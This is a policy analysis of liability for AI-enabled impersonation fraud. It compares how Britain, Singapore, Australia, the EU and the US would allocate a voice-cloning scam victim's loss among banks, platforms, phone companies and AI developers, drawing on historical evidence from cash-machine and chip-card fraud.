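A regulator could test for some precautions without waiting for a fraud. The clearest example is Lui and Miglionico's proposal that developers verify consent before processing an identifiable person's image or voice. A voice-cloning company could, for instance, ask the speaker to read out a new sentence, which criminals with only a holiday video of that person could not easily supply. The company would breach the duty by cloning a voice without recorded consent, which an inspector could prove by uploading a colleague's voice and getting back a clone.

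Developers would check customers' identities much as banks do when opening accounts. A developer would be in breach if it sold access to an unidentified customer or kept using a check it knew to be useless, but not merely because a competent forgery got through. Criminals who can recruit students to lend their bank accounts can presumably also recruit them to lend their names for software subscriptions.

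A duty to mark AI output would require software to embed a signal that other software can read. Compliance would again be easy to test, since a tool whose recordings lacked the signal would breach the duty. Joan would hear nothing unusual, so the mark would help her only if her phone or network checked for it during the call. Visible labels serve people better, but Lui and Miglionico cite experiments in which general warnings about deepfakes led people to distrust real videos too.

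Monitoring is harder to turn into a rule because some frauds will get past even a careful company. The law would have to define the care it expects, such as reviewing suspicious accounts and closing accounts after credible warnings. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has considered such a test. It first proposed to ban anyone from supplying the "means and instrumentalities" for impersonation fraud, then left that out of its final rule in 2024, according to the law firm Wiley's *FTC Targets AI and Potentially More in Impersonation-Fraud Rulemaking*. Legal Dive quotes the agency as saying the provision "warrants further analysis", and notes that it could have covered payment platforms as well as AI companies.

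The FTC raised the idea again in a supplementary proposal that would also ban the impersonation of individuals. WilmerHale's *FTC Proposes Rule to Make Impersonating Government Entities and Businesses Unlawful* (2024) gives the example of a developer whose tool makes deepfakes of tax officials. The developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that scammers would use the tool to deceive people about their taxes. That test is easy to apply to a narrow tool, but a general voice-cloning company knows that some customer will commit fraud. If that were enough for liability, the company could not sell its product. A workable rule would have to depend on what the company knew about a particular customer.

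A developer could also have to report suspicious customers to the authorities, as banks do. It would breach this duty if its staff suspected fraud and did not report it. Such a report could be more useful than a bank's, because the customer's AI account might contain a list of people the gang had not yet called. If Joan were on the list, her bank could watch her account before the gang called her. The drawback is that developers would be passing on what people had typed in private, and would sometimes report honest users.

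A rule that makes AI developers liable for losses does not have to list the precautions they must take. Under Hsu's split, a developer would pay a share of the loss if its platform had played a role, and the victim would not have to prove a breach. Under Lui and Miglionico's rule, the victim would have to show that the developer was careless. Lui and Miglionico would also treat a developer as grossly negligent if it did not use digital forensic techniques, which can verify where a video came from, and in that case would hold careless supervisors personally liable.

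### What the law requires in December 2026

Some AI developers already commit a crime by supplying their products. Hsu mentioned FraudGPT, a chatbot that criminals advertised on the dark web. In England, the Fraud Act 2006 makes it an offence to supply a program knowing that it was designed for fraud. The open question is whether to put a duty on companies whose products are lawful.

| Law | Status | What it requires of developers | Bearing on fraud |
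|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Applies from 2 August 2026, subject to a proposed delay for older systems | Mark synthetic audio, images, video and text so that software can detect them | Indirect |
| EU AI Act, Articles 53 and 55 | Apply from 2 August 2025 | Document general-purpose models; for the most powerful, assess and reduce systemic risks | Slight |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Member states must apply it from 9 December 2026 | Pay for damage from defective software, regardless of fault | Excludes purely financial loss |
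| California's frontier AI law (SB 53) | In force since 1 January 2026 | Publish safety plans and report critical incidents | Only for catastrophes |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed December 2025; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Similar to California's | Only for catastrophes |
| China's deep synthesis rules | In force since January 2023 | Check users' identities; tell users to get consent before editing someone's face or voice | Direct |
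| China's labelling measures | In force since 1 September 2025 | Add visible or audible labels and hidden ones | Indirect |

China's rules come closest to the duties above, though they make the user responsible for getting consent. The EU's marking duty covers cloned voices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving systems already on sale until February 2027 to comply, and the European Parliament wanted a shorter delay, so when older voice-cloning tools must comply depends on the final terms. Tools launched since 2 August 2026 must already comply. The Commission also proposed postponing the Act's rules on high-risk systems, but these concern uses such as hiring and credit scoring. The list of high-risk uses refers to financial fraud only to exempt software that detects it.

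California's law shows how little the frontier AI laws address everyday fraud. It covers theft by false pretences committed by an AI system without meaningful human supervision, but only if a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion of damage. Britain's total losses to authorised push payment (APP) fraud in 2025 were below $1 billion.

Lui and Miglionico expect the EU's Product Liability Directive to make producers of deepfake software accountable to victims. Coyle reads the directive more narrowly, in a way that matters more for fraud. On that reading, software producers are strictly liable, but the directive does not cover money that someone loses solely through a payment. A victim like Joan in Germany who lost only her savings could not use it. Britain has no liability regime specific to AI, and Coyle notes that strict product liability there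 is still largely confined to physical goods.

A US Senate panel warned in July 2026 that deepfakes and cloned voices were exposing older Americans to scams, according to IANS's *US Senate warns AI scams threaten senior citizens* (2026). Most AI bills and drafts address issues other than scams, though a few might help fraud victims.

The AI LEAD Act (S.2937) would extend product liability to AI systems. It was introduced on 29 September 2025, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems* (2025). Developers could face claims for defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty and strict liability (National Law Review, *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*, 2025). Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* lists the existence of a reasonable alternative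 design as one ground for a claim, and a victim could argue that a consent check was such a design. The Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn, would give developers a duty of care to prevent foreseeable harm (Barnes & Thornburg, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*, March 2026).

The NO FAKES Act (S.4591), which the Senate Judiciary Committee advanced on 18 June 2026, would protect every American's voice and likeness from unauthorised AI clones. Ripon Advance's *Senate Judiciary Committee passes Blackburn's bipartisan NO FAKES Act* (2026) quotes Blackburn presenting it partly as a measure against scammers. But Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) describes a duty on online platforms to take down unlicensed deepfake images. Taking down published copies would not stop a scammer from using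 a cloned voice in a private phone call.

Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, reports that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill in the autumn to make the operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking. Agents are programs that carry out tasks on their own. The bill would not cover criminals who talk a victim into paying. Its prospects are uncertain because Hawley's stance puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026).

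On 7 October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act. According to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, it aims to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers for damages. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, describes the draft as covering harm that developers' agents cause, so it may not help someone whom criminals deceived with an ordinary voice tool.

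Other drafts focus on the most powerful models. The Great American AI Act, which Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte released as a discussion draft on 4 June 2026, covers transparency and audits, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). It would also override state AI laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports, which could affect the laws in California and New York. A House bill of 25 June would make developers report their models' dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). Banks' suspicious activity reports, by contrast, concern customers.

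### Proving that a model caused a loss

Suppose Joan's bank had not refunded her and she sued the voice-cloning company for negligence. She would have to establish several things:

1. The voice was synthetic, although nobody recorded the call.
2. This company's software produced it, and not a competitor's or an open-weight model.
3. The clone made the difference, so that she would not have paid after a text message or a call from a bad mimic.
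4. The missing precaution made the difference too. If the company had refused, the criminals might simply have used another tool.
5. The company owed a duty of care to a stranger who had never been its customer.

The fourth point is probably the hardest, because one company's carelessness matters less when substitutes are easier to find. English courts have also been cautious on the fifth. Lui and Miglionico cite a 2025 case, *Santander v CCP Graduate School*, in which the High Court accepted that a bank may foresee harm to third parties once it knows that fraudsters have used one of its accounts. But the court held that the bank's relationship with those victims was not close enough to create a duty. A software company that never handled the money would seem to have an even more distant relationship with them.

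Real frauds also have many causes. On 18 June 2024, scammers took $50,000 in cryptocurrency in two hours with a deepfake video of Elon Musk. Lui and Miglionico point out that the video was only one element. The scammers streamed it on YouTube channels with many subscribers, which they had rebranded to look like Tesla's official channel. They also used a QR code to move viewers to their phones, where they were less likely to encounter scam detection. A court would have little basis for deciding what percentage of the loss to attribute to the video.

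Lawyers have proposed several ways round these difficulties. One is to presume the missing link unless the company disproves it. Coyle notes that the EU's new directive lets courts presume a defect or its causal role in some circumstances, though this does not help with purely financial loss. The Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make negligence claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

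Another option is joint and several liability, under which the victim can recover the full amount from any one of the responsible firms, and the firms then divide the cost among themselves. Joan wouldn't have to work out percentages, but she would still have to find at least one responsible firm. Omri Ben-Shahar, whose work Lui and Miglionico discuss, proposes that each party's share should depend on a score for how safely it usually behaves, so a company with strong consent checks would pay less. Lui and Miglionico doubt that anyone could collect the data to score anonymous scammers, but a regulator could score the companies.

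Under Hsu's fixed split, the parties would no longer argue about fault or percentages, only about whether AI played a role. Machine-readable marks could help settle that question if they identified the tool and someone had kept a recording. Even so, developers and banks would have opposite interests in every case. In Joan's case, a finding that AI was involved would save her two banks £3,333 each.

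Lui and Miglionico mention a compensation fund for stock exchanges, in which the exchanges jointly pay for losses that one of them cannot cover. If AI developers paid a levy into a similar fund for fraud victims, nobody would need to trace a voice to the developer whose AI produced it. However, a flat levy would not reward developers for being careful.

The remaining option is to separate precautions from compensation. A regulator could fine a voice-cloning company for skipping consent checks whether or not anyone lost money, and the banks could refund Joan under the existing rule. This avoids all five problems and is the easiest form of developer duty to defend, but it would not achieve Hsu's aim of making AI companies share the cost.

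### If AI becomes far more capable

Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for defences outside the model depends on banks and other defenders having time to adapt. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disputes their wider view of AI. The group expected AI to start improving itself within two to ten years and to become capable enough to overturn assumptions about what it cannot do. It also rejects the claim that people can manage the risk by controlling AI systems without first making sure the systems have the right aims.

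The AI Futures Project's argument about adoption applies most directly to fraud. Narayanan and Kapoor expect new AI to spread slowly in work where mistakes can do serious harm, because institutions are careful. The project replies that the most aggressive users set the pace, citing a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals to adopt it. Fraudsters are among the most aggressive users. Unlike banks, they do not have to test a new model for fairness or explain it to regulators, so each jump in capability could give criminals a period when banks' checks are out of date.

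More capable AI would also let criminals use a single agent to carry out an entire fraud more often. A developer that hosted the agent would then have the context that Narayanan and Kapoor believe a model lacks.

This reply is hard to use in support of a duty on today's voice-cloning companies, for two reasons. Banks can use better AI too, and nobody knows whether faster progress would favour them or the criminals. A convincing copy of Mark's voice also does not require a model near the frontier, so rules on the most advanced developers would leave Joan's callers with the tools they already have. The AI Futures Project's forecasts better support regulating companies that host highly capable agents before similar agents are available as open-weight models.

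## The case for dividing the loss among banks, online platforms and phone companies

Besides Joan's two banks and the voice-cloning company, the video platform where the criminals copied profiles and the phone company that carried their call could also have stopped them. People who want to divide the loss argue that a scam passes through several firms, each able to stop part of it, so a rule that makes only one of them pay gives the others less incentive to act. A social network that loses nothing when criminals defraud its users has little financial reason to turn away a scammer who pays for adverts.

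British banks support this argument with UK Finance's figures on where APP fraud begins. Online platforms and telecoms networks each accounted for a third of the losses, but 58% of cases began online and only 16% on telecoms networks. A scam that began with a call or text therefore cost its victim, on average, more than three times as much as one that began online. Platforms would pay most of the bill under a rule that charged firms by the number of cases, but phone companies would pay as much as platforms if it charged them by the money lost.

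A scam's starting point can be hard to identify, because a criminal may meet a victim through an advert, move the conversation to a messaging app and complete the scam by phone. But banks are not alone in blaming platforms. On 3 December 2026 the European Commission accused Meta of failing to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam adverts, according to PYMNTS's *EU Wants Meta to Beef Up Anti-Scam Protections* (2026).

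### Equal shares or payment for failure

A government can split every loss among the firms in fixed shares, or it can charge only the firms that failed to take a precaution.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 scams of £2,000 each pass through a platform, a phone company and a bank in turn. Each firm can buy a filter for £20,000 that stops a quarter of the scams that reach it. All three filters are worth buying, because even the last one prevents about £28,000 of losses.

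| Rule | Who buys a filter | Fraud losses | Losses plus filters | Victims bear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victims bear every loss | Nobody | £200,000 | £200,000 | £200,000 |
| The bank repays everything | The bank | £150,000 | £170,000 | Nothing |
| Each firm repays a third | Nobody | £200,000 | £200,000 | Nothing |
| A firm without a filter repays everything | All three | £84,400 | £144,400 | £84,400 |

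In this example, if the bank repays the whole loss, a filter saves it £50,000, so it buys one, but the online platform and the phone company have no reason to. If the three firms split the loss equally, a filter saves its buyer only a third of £50,000, which is less than it costs, so none of them buys one. If any firm without a filter must bear the whole remaining loss, all three buy one.

Under that rule, victims get nothing back if the bank, the platform and the phone company were all careful and the scam still succeeded. The regulator also has to choose the right precaution, because a firm that has bought the approved filter gains nothing from inventing a better one.

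Britain divides the loss in fixed shares. Singapore and Australia have chosen to hold firms liable for their failures, and the EU is combining that approach with an automatic refund for one kind of scam.

### Singapore: the bank, then the phone company, then the customer

Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework took effect on 16 December 2024. The Monetary Authority of Singapore, which supervises banks, and the Infocomm Media Development Authority, which supervises phone companies, issued it as guidelines. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore* (2024), the two regulators expect a firm to bear any losses arising from its failure to carry out its duties.

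The framework is narrow. IMDA's *Shared Responsibility Framework for Phishing Scams* (2023) limits it to "unauthorised transactions arising from phishing scams", so Joan's own payment seems to fall outside it. To see how it works, suppose instead that a text message posing as her bank had led her to a fake website. She typed in her details there, and the criminals used them to take the £20,000 themselves. The firms and Joan would then go through what the regulators call a waterfall:

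1. The bank comes first. Among other things, it must impose a 12-hour wait on risky actions after someone activates a new security token, alert the customer at once to outgoing payments, and let her freeze the account at any hour. If it missed a relevant duty, it bears the £20,000.
2. If the bank did everything required, the phone company comes next. It must block texts that use an organisation's name without coming through an authorised route, and filter out texts with known scam links. If it missed a relevant duty, it bears the loss.
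3. If both firms did their part, Joan bears the loss.

The order follows the regulators' view of each firm's role. The Asian Banker's *MAS and IMDA consult on shared framework against phishing* describes banks as gatekeepers against money flowing out and phone companies as playing a supporting role because they carry the texts that banks send to customers. Malay Mail (2023) reported that when the regulators proposed the scheme, they knew of no other country that had included phone companies in one.

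After the consultation, Singapore's regulators added fraud surveillance to banks' duties, according to Reed Smith's *Singapore to implement Shared Responsibility Framework for phishing scams* (2024). This requires banks to look for theft themselves, whereas their other duties mostly help customers notice it.

A waterfall avoids arguments about percentages. But a phone company pays only if the bank has done nothing wrong, so a careless phone company pays nothing if the bank was careless too. The order leaves out social media platforms, which Singapore deals with under separate laws.

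### Australia: reasonable steps for three industries

Australia's parliament passed the Scams Prevention Framework Act in February 2025. Once the government designates an industry under the Act, firms in that industry must follow six principles, on governance, prevention, detection, disruption, response and reporting. Three of the six require a firm to take "reasonable steps", and a breach of any of them can lead to large civil penalties, according to Financier Worldwide's *Australia's world-leading scams prevention framework is nearing implementation*. A code for each industry sets out more specific steps.

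The Australian government has designated banks, telecoms companies and digital platforms under the Scams Prevention Framework, which comes fully into effect on 31 March 2027 (Corrs Chambers Westgarth, *Developing the Scams Prevention Framework*, 2026), so in December 2026 the main duties do not yet bind anyone. The industry codes will not start before 31 March 2027 either, according to the explanatory notes that the Australian Treasury (2026) published with its drafts.

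The government also had to decide which firms were too small or marginal to cover. In its *Guide to Scams Prevention Framework rules and sector codes consultation* (2026), the Treasury proposed tests for platforms based on 200,000 average monthly Australian users and global revenue of more than A$1 billion. The Federal Register of Legislation (2026) lists an instrument of 31 August 2026 with user and revenue tests and exceptions for each of the three industries. Thresholds spare small firms the cost of compliance, but criminals can move to the platforms that are exempt.

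Australia has neither Singapore's fixed order of payment nor Britain's automatic refund. A victim would complain to the firms involved and, if they refused to pay, take the case to an outside dispute scheme. HSF Kramer's *Stage 1 of the Scams Prevention Framework* (2026) reports that, as of June, the Treasury had published only preliminary proposals for how firms should handle complaints and had not yet issued the instrument that would make the Australian Financial Complaints Authority the outside scheme.

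These details will largely decide how well victims do. Joan can show that she lost £20,000, but she cannot know what her phone company's filters did that afternoon. If victims have to prove that each firm fell short, few will succeed. If each firm has to open its records to the dispute scheme, the scheme can compare them and divide the loss.

### The EU: refunds from banks, and some repayment by platforms

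The EU's Payment Services Regulation is not yet law. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, agreed on it in November 2025. *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reports that the Council adopted its position on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to 0. *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (The Portugal Brief, 2026) reports that a parliamentary committee approved the text on 1 December and that Parliament's calendar lists the final vote for 14 December. Most of the regulation's rules apply 21 months after it enters into force, so banks will not have to follow them before about October 2028.

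The Council of the European Union's compromise text of April 2026, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), gives customers several routes to a refund. The simplest applies when criminals pose as the customer's own bank through its phone number, email address, website or app. The bank must refund the full amount if the customer tells it promptly and reports the fraud to the police. It has 15 business days to pay or justify a refusal, and it can refuse only if it proves fraud or gross negligence by the customer.

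The negotiators chose not to extend this refund to every scam because they thought that would cost payment firms too much and might make customers less careful. The text still lets any member state give its own customers wider rights.

Other routes depend on what the banks did:

- Both banks must monitor payments for fraud. If the sending bank cannot show that both did so, it must refund the customer.
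- A sending bank with objectively justified reasons to suspect fraud must suspend the payment. If it lets the payment through, the customer does not bear the loss.
- A receiving bank must return the money when the reasons for suspicion are "clear and incontrovertible". If it releases the money to the account holder anyway, the customer again does not bear the loss.

An unusual payment alone is not enough reason for suspicion. That protects people who are really buying a flat, but it also gives a bank an argument against refunding someone like Joan.

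Customers will also be able to set spending limits. Raising a limit through an app will take four hours by default, The Portugal Brief reports. Joan's callers gave her until five o'clock, so a low limit would probably have made her miss their deadline and given her time to ring Mark.

#### What platforms and phone companies must do

Very large platforms and search engines must ask advertisers of regulated financial services for proof of authorisation, make best efforts to check it, and refuse the advert if the proof does not arrive. They must also open a dedicated channel to banks or join an information-sharing system, and they must warn users about new scams. Under a second Council of the European Union document, the European Commission is in charge of enforcing the rules on these companies.

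A platform may also have to repay a bank if it fails to remove fraudulent content that someone has told it about, according to the European Parliament's summary in *Payment services deal*. René Repasi, who led Parliament's negotiations on the regulation, called this provision a win for Parliament.

The win is smaller than it sounds because, under the compromise text, a platform repays only what the bank refunded for an unauthorised payment or for a scam in which the criminal posed as the bank. Suppose a Facebook advert leads a Belgian pensioner to put €50,000 into a fake trading scheme. The pensioner authorised the payment and nobody posed as the bank, so the bank does not owe the automatic refund and Meta has nothing to repay under this provision. The main protection in that case is the check on advertisers. Investment scams cost British victims more than any other type of APP fraud, so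 the gap is large if the European pattern is similar.

Phone companies must take measures to detect and prevent impersonation fraud, including calls that display a false number. They do not share the loss under the regulation, so a bank that wants money from a phone company has to rely on national law. The negotiators also ruled out general monitoring of what people say in calls and messages, so a European phone company could check the number that Joan's callers displayed but could not listen for a cloned voice.

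The Commission must review the rules on platforms and phone companies five years after the regulation enters into force, and the scope of the refund after seven, which is a long time if criminals adapt quickly.

### Can platforms stop a scam without seeing the payment?

The European Centre for International Political Economy (ECIPE), a think tank in Brussels, opposes platform liability, arguing that platforms cannot see payments. A platform does not know whether someone who clicked on an advert sent any money, how much, or to whose account. A bank does, so on this view the bank is the least-cost avoider, and a charge on platforms punishes them for something they cannot control.

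Supporters of shared liability reply that platforms can see the advert and the account that placed it. An advert for a fake trading scheme may be shown to thousands of people for days before anyone pays. If the platform removes it, all of them are protected, including those whose banks have poor fraud checks. The EU negotiators accepted part of this argument, reasoning that platforms and messaging services have different data from banks and so see different signs of fraud.

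Banks can also give platforms the information they lack. Under the EU text, a bank that learns that a fraud began with online content must tell the company that hosts it. Once the first victim's bank has reported the fraud, the platform can prevent further losses for a few pence by taking the advert down, without ever seeing a payment. It is hard to argue that anyone else could do so more cheaply.

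The reply is stronger for public adverts than for private contact. A platform could have noticed that an account was copying profiles in bulk, but it had no sign that Joan was on the criminals' list. Rules that depend on notice are also difficult to apply because a scammer can repost the same advert under a new name, and the bank then has to report it again. Because a platform becomes liable only once it is aware of the content, it may prefer not to look very hard. Requiring proof of authorisation before an advert runs avoids relying on notice, although a criminal can copy a real firm's registration number.

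### Who would pay Joan's £20,000

The answer in each country depends on whether Joan thought she was talking to her son or to her bank. In both versions in the table, she makes the payment herself, to an account in the same country.

| Place | Caller poses as her son | Caller uses her bank's phone number | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Joan | Joan | In effect, but only for payments that criminals make |
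| Australia | Any bank or phone company that failed to take reasonable steps; otherwise Joan | The same | Duties start on 31 March 2027 |
| EU | Joan, unless a bank skipped its monitoring or ignored good reasons for suspicion | Her bank, unless she was grossly negligent | Final vote due on 14 December; applies from late 2028 |
| UK | Both banks, about £10,000 each, whether or not they failed | The same | In force since October 2024 |
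| US | Usually Joan | Usually Joan | Federal law protects customers mainly against unauthorised payments |

Even if Singapore's rules had a different scope, Joan's phone company would bear little responsibility, because its duties concern text messages, not the phone calls she received.

If Joan lived in Australia, she would have several possible claims once the duties start. Her bank might have failed to warn her or to hold a payment far larger than usual, the student's bank might have missed the signs of a mule account, and her phone company might have carried a call with a false number. A platform would be harder to pursue, since she would have to connect the callers to an account that copied her son's profile. Nobody yet knows how the dispute scheme would divide the £20,000 if two or three of these firms had breached their duties.

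In the EU, her claim would depend on what the banks knew. A large payment to a new account is unusual, but that alone does not oblige her bank to suspend it. Her claim would be stronger if another victim had already reported the student's account. The regulation makes banks share information about suspected fraud, so her bank might have had that report, and the bank would bear the burden of proof.

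The voice-cloning company pays nothing anywhere in the table. Singapore's framework covers banks and phone companies, and Australia's designation covers those two industries and digital platforms. According to the European Parliament, the EU regulation covers payment firms, the technical companies that support them and, in some cases, communications providers and online platforms. None of the three imposes duties on companies for developing AI. A company like Meta, which builds AI models and also runs social networks, has duties in Australia and the EU because of the networks.

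A voice-cloning service that stores its customers' recordings might conceivably count as a hosting company under EU law. Even then, it would owe a bank money only if it knew about the illegal recording and left it in place, and only for the kinds of fraud the bank must refund. Australia could add AI developers more easily, because its government can designate further industries. Hsu's proposal to charge the AI platform a third of the loss therefore goes further than any of these systems.

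### What has happened to losses

Singapore's police recorded about S$1.1 billion of scam losses in 2024. In the first half of 2025, the first six months under the framework, losses were about S$456 million, roughly 13% less than a year earlier. The framework can explain only a small part of this drop, because it does not cover payments that victims send themselves, as they did in about four out of five scams reported in 2024.

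Singapore had also required organisations since January 2023 to register the names they use in text messages, and its banks began in 2024 to phase out one-time passcodes for customers who log in with a digital token. From July 2025 the police could order banks to restrict the account of a victim who refused to believe that a scam was under way, which makes later figures harder still to interpret. A better test would compare losses from phishing that ended in an unauthorised payment with losses from scams that the framework leaves out, over the same period. If the phishing losses fell much faster, the duties on banks and phone companies would be a plausible reason.

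Australia's scam losses fell by about a third in two years without any of these duties. Australians lost about A$3.1 billion to scams in 2022 and A$2.74 billion in 2023. For 2024, ANAO, the government's auditor, cites a figure from the competition regulator of at least A$2.03 billion, from 494,732 reports. Parliament did not pass the Act until February 2025.

Voluntary measures may account for much of the improvement. The government opened a National Anti-Scam Centre in July 2023, and that November the banks agreed among themselves to introduce name checks and more warnings. Opponents of new duties can fairly cite this record. Supporters can answer that firms knew legislation was coming, because the government was already consulting on compulsory codes, and that the improvement did not last. Losses reported to Scamwatch, the government's main reporting service, were more than a quarter higher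 in the first four months of 2025 than in the same months of 2024.

A fall in Australian losses after March 2027 would prove little by itself, because losses had fallen before. It would be better to compare platforms just above the framework's size thresholds with those just below. If scams decline on the larger platforms and continue on the smaller ones, the duties are probably having an effect, though researchers would still have to check whether the criminals had moved to the smaller platforms.

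## What other shifts of liability did to fraud

Firms in Britain and Singapore have been liable for scam losses only since late 2024. Before that, liability for fraud had shifted among banks, shops and customers several times, and those earlier changes have had years or decades to show results. None of them involved AI, and most concerned payments that the customer had not made. They still help test the claim that firms will find ways to prevent fraud if they have to pay for it.

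### Cash machines in the US and Britain

In the early 1990s the United States and Britain had opposite rules about who bore the loss when a customer denied making a withdrawal that the bank's computer had recorded. In the American case *Judd v Citibank*, Dorothy Judd disputed several withdrawals, and the judge ruled that the bank could not rely on the claim that its systems were infallible, because no customer could disprove it. Federal Reserve rules required banks to refund disputed withdrawals unless they could prove that the customer was cheating. British banks usually told customers who complained that they were lying or mistaken, or that a friend or relative had robbed them.

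Ross Anderson, a Cambridge computer scientist, interviewed former bank staff and criminals and read victims' statements for *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993), a study of how cash machines were robbed. Many of the thefts were simple. In Hastings, a bank clerk issued an extra card on a customer's account and took out £200 on 43 occasions. The bank did not believe the customer, and it found the thief only because he confessed. In June 1992 the minister responsible for banks said that errors affected at most two in three million withdrawals. That estimate rose in stages to one in 34,000 during a lawsuit by hundreds of customers. Anderson guessed that the rate was one in 10,000.

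British bankers predicted that automatic refunds would bring huge numbers of false claims. In the US, false claims cost the average bank about $15,000 a year. That gives some support to the case for scam refunds, although lying about a withdrawal is a different problem from becoming careless because the bank will pay.

A year later Anderson reported in *Liability and Computer Security* that American banks spent less on security than British banks even though they bore the losses, which seems to contradict the theory. British banks kept customers' PINs in tamper-resistant hardware, while most American banks encrypted them in ordinary software. Anderson concluded that British banks bought the hardware mainly to have something to point to in a dispute. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), he added that American banks had "suffered much less fraud" because they spent their smaller budgets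 more effectively.

This has become a standard example of liability reducing fraud, but the support for it is thin. The 1993 survey was designed to record how cash machines fail, not to count the fraud in each country. The customers suing the British banks had also hired Anderson as their expert. The 2001 article does not quantify the difference in fraud. The explanation also came years after the survey. Anderson (2012) recalled in *Security Economics* that the low American spending puzzled him until 2000, when the economist Hal Varian suggested that British banks had grown careless because the law shielded them.

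The cases are more convincing evidence of how liability affects a bank's response to complaints. A bank that must refund the customer or prove fraud has a reason to investigate, and banks in New York and Los Angeles installed cameras at their cash machines to settle disputes. If a bank can send the customer away, it learns nothing about its own weaknesses, and dishonest staff know that nobody will look for them.

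### Chip cards in American shops

The data on the move to chip cards are much better. Before October 2015, when a criminal paid in a shop with a counterfeit card, the loss normally fell on the issuer, the bank that gave the customer the card. In 2011 and 2012 the card networks, such as Visa, which connect issuers and merchants, announced that from October 2015 the merchant would bear the loss if the card had a chip and the merchant had no terminal to read it. The issuer would still pay if both sides had adopted the chip, or if neither had. Petrol stations had until October 2020.

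A chip generates a new code for each payment, so a criminal cannot reuse data copied from an earlier one. The rule appears to have led merchants to buy chip terminals. Chip terminals read chip cards in under 5% of in-person credit and ordinary debit card payments in 2015, and in nearly 90% in 2022.

In *Did Card-Present Fraud Rates Decline in the United States* (2025), Fumiko Hayashi of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City checked whether fraud fell as well. Hayashi used the Federal Reserve's regular surveys of large debit card issuers and separated two kinds of network. Visa, Mastercard and Discover are dual-message networks, which send one message to approve a payment and another to settle it. They grew out of credit cards, so customers traditionally signed. Single-message networks, such as STAR and NYCE, do both with one message. They grew out of cash machines, so customers traditionally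 typed a PIN. Hayashi measured fraud in basis points, where one basis point is $1 of fraud for every $10,000 spent.

| Fraud on in-person debit card payments, basis points | 2015 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit cards, dual-message networks | 9.0 | 9.1 |
| Counterfeit cards, single-message networks | 3.2 | 1.7 |
| Lost or stolen cards, dual-message networks | 1.6 | 4.5 |
| Lost or stolen cards, single-message networks | 1.1 | about 1.6 |

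After six years, counterfeit fraud on the dual-message networks had returned to its starting level. In Australia and France, counterfeit fraud on credit and debit cards combined was about 0.1 basis points in 2021.

The rule's early results were misleading. By 2017, counterfeit fraud had fallen to 6.6 basis points on the dual-message networks and risen to 4.4 on the others, the opposite of the eventual outcome. This is a good reason to be cautious about judging any liability rule after two years.

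Hayashi thinks some of the increase after 2017 may have happened because American cards kept their magnetic stripes. Criminals copy the stripe with devices fitted to cash machines and fuel pumps, then make a card with a deliberately damaged chip. The terminal cannot read the chip, so it reads the stripe instead.

The missing PIN explains more of the fraud with lost and stolen cards. A chip proves that the card is genuine, but not that the person holding it is the owner. Many countries introduced the chip and the PIN together. The American dual-message networks kept the signature and then dropped it in 2018, so a thief could often just use a stolen card. The single-message networks mostly still required a PIN, although some had begun to waive it for small payments.

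The division of losses also changed. On dual-message networks in 2021, merchants lost 7.9 basis points to in-person fraud. Issuers lost 4.3 basis points, less than in 2015 even though total fraud had risen. Cardholders lost 2.5 basis points, much more than before, and Hayashi could not establish why.

Merchants could buy a terminal, but only the networks and issuers could decide to require a PIN or abolish the magnetic stripe, and the issuers' losses were falling. The rule therefore made merchants bear more of the losses from weaknesses that other firms were better able to fix.

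The evidence has limits. Hayashi compared fraud before and after the change, with no comparison group of merchants exempt from the rule. Criminals shut out of shops in other countries might have turned to the US more if it had not adopted the chip. The two kinds of network may also handle different kinds of purchases, so the PIN is not the only possible reason for the gap between them. The issuers in the data account for just over two-thirds of debit spending, and nobody has published comparable figures for credit cards since 2016.

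Newer data also weaken the contrast. *New Data on Card-Present and Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates* (Hayashi, 2026) found that between 2021 and 2023 in-person fraud fell on the dual-message networks and rose on the single-message ones. According to a summary by the law firm Orrick (2026), counterfeit fraud followed the same pattern, though its rate was still higher on the dual-message networks, and fraud with lost and stolen cards kept rising on both. A PIN evidently helps, but criminals can get round it by recording the PIN while copying the stripe.

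### Whether the criminals went online

In its first year, the American shift seemed to move fraud online. The Federal Reserve (2018) surveyed the card networks and found that in-person fraud fell from $3.7 billion in 2015 to $2.9 billion in 2016, while fraud on remote payments, mostly online, rose from $3.4 billion to $4.6 billion. Across all card payments, fraud per $10,000 spent barely changed, from $13.55 to $13.45. European countries had already seen something similar. Anderson, in *Failures on fraud* (2008), compared Europe's adoption of chip cards to a bulldozer "diverting flows of wickedness but not damming them".

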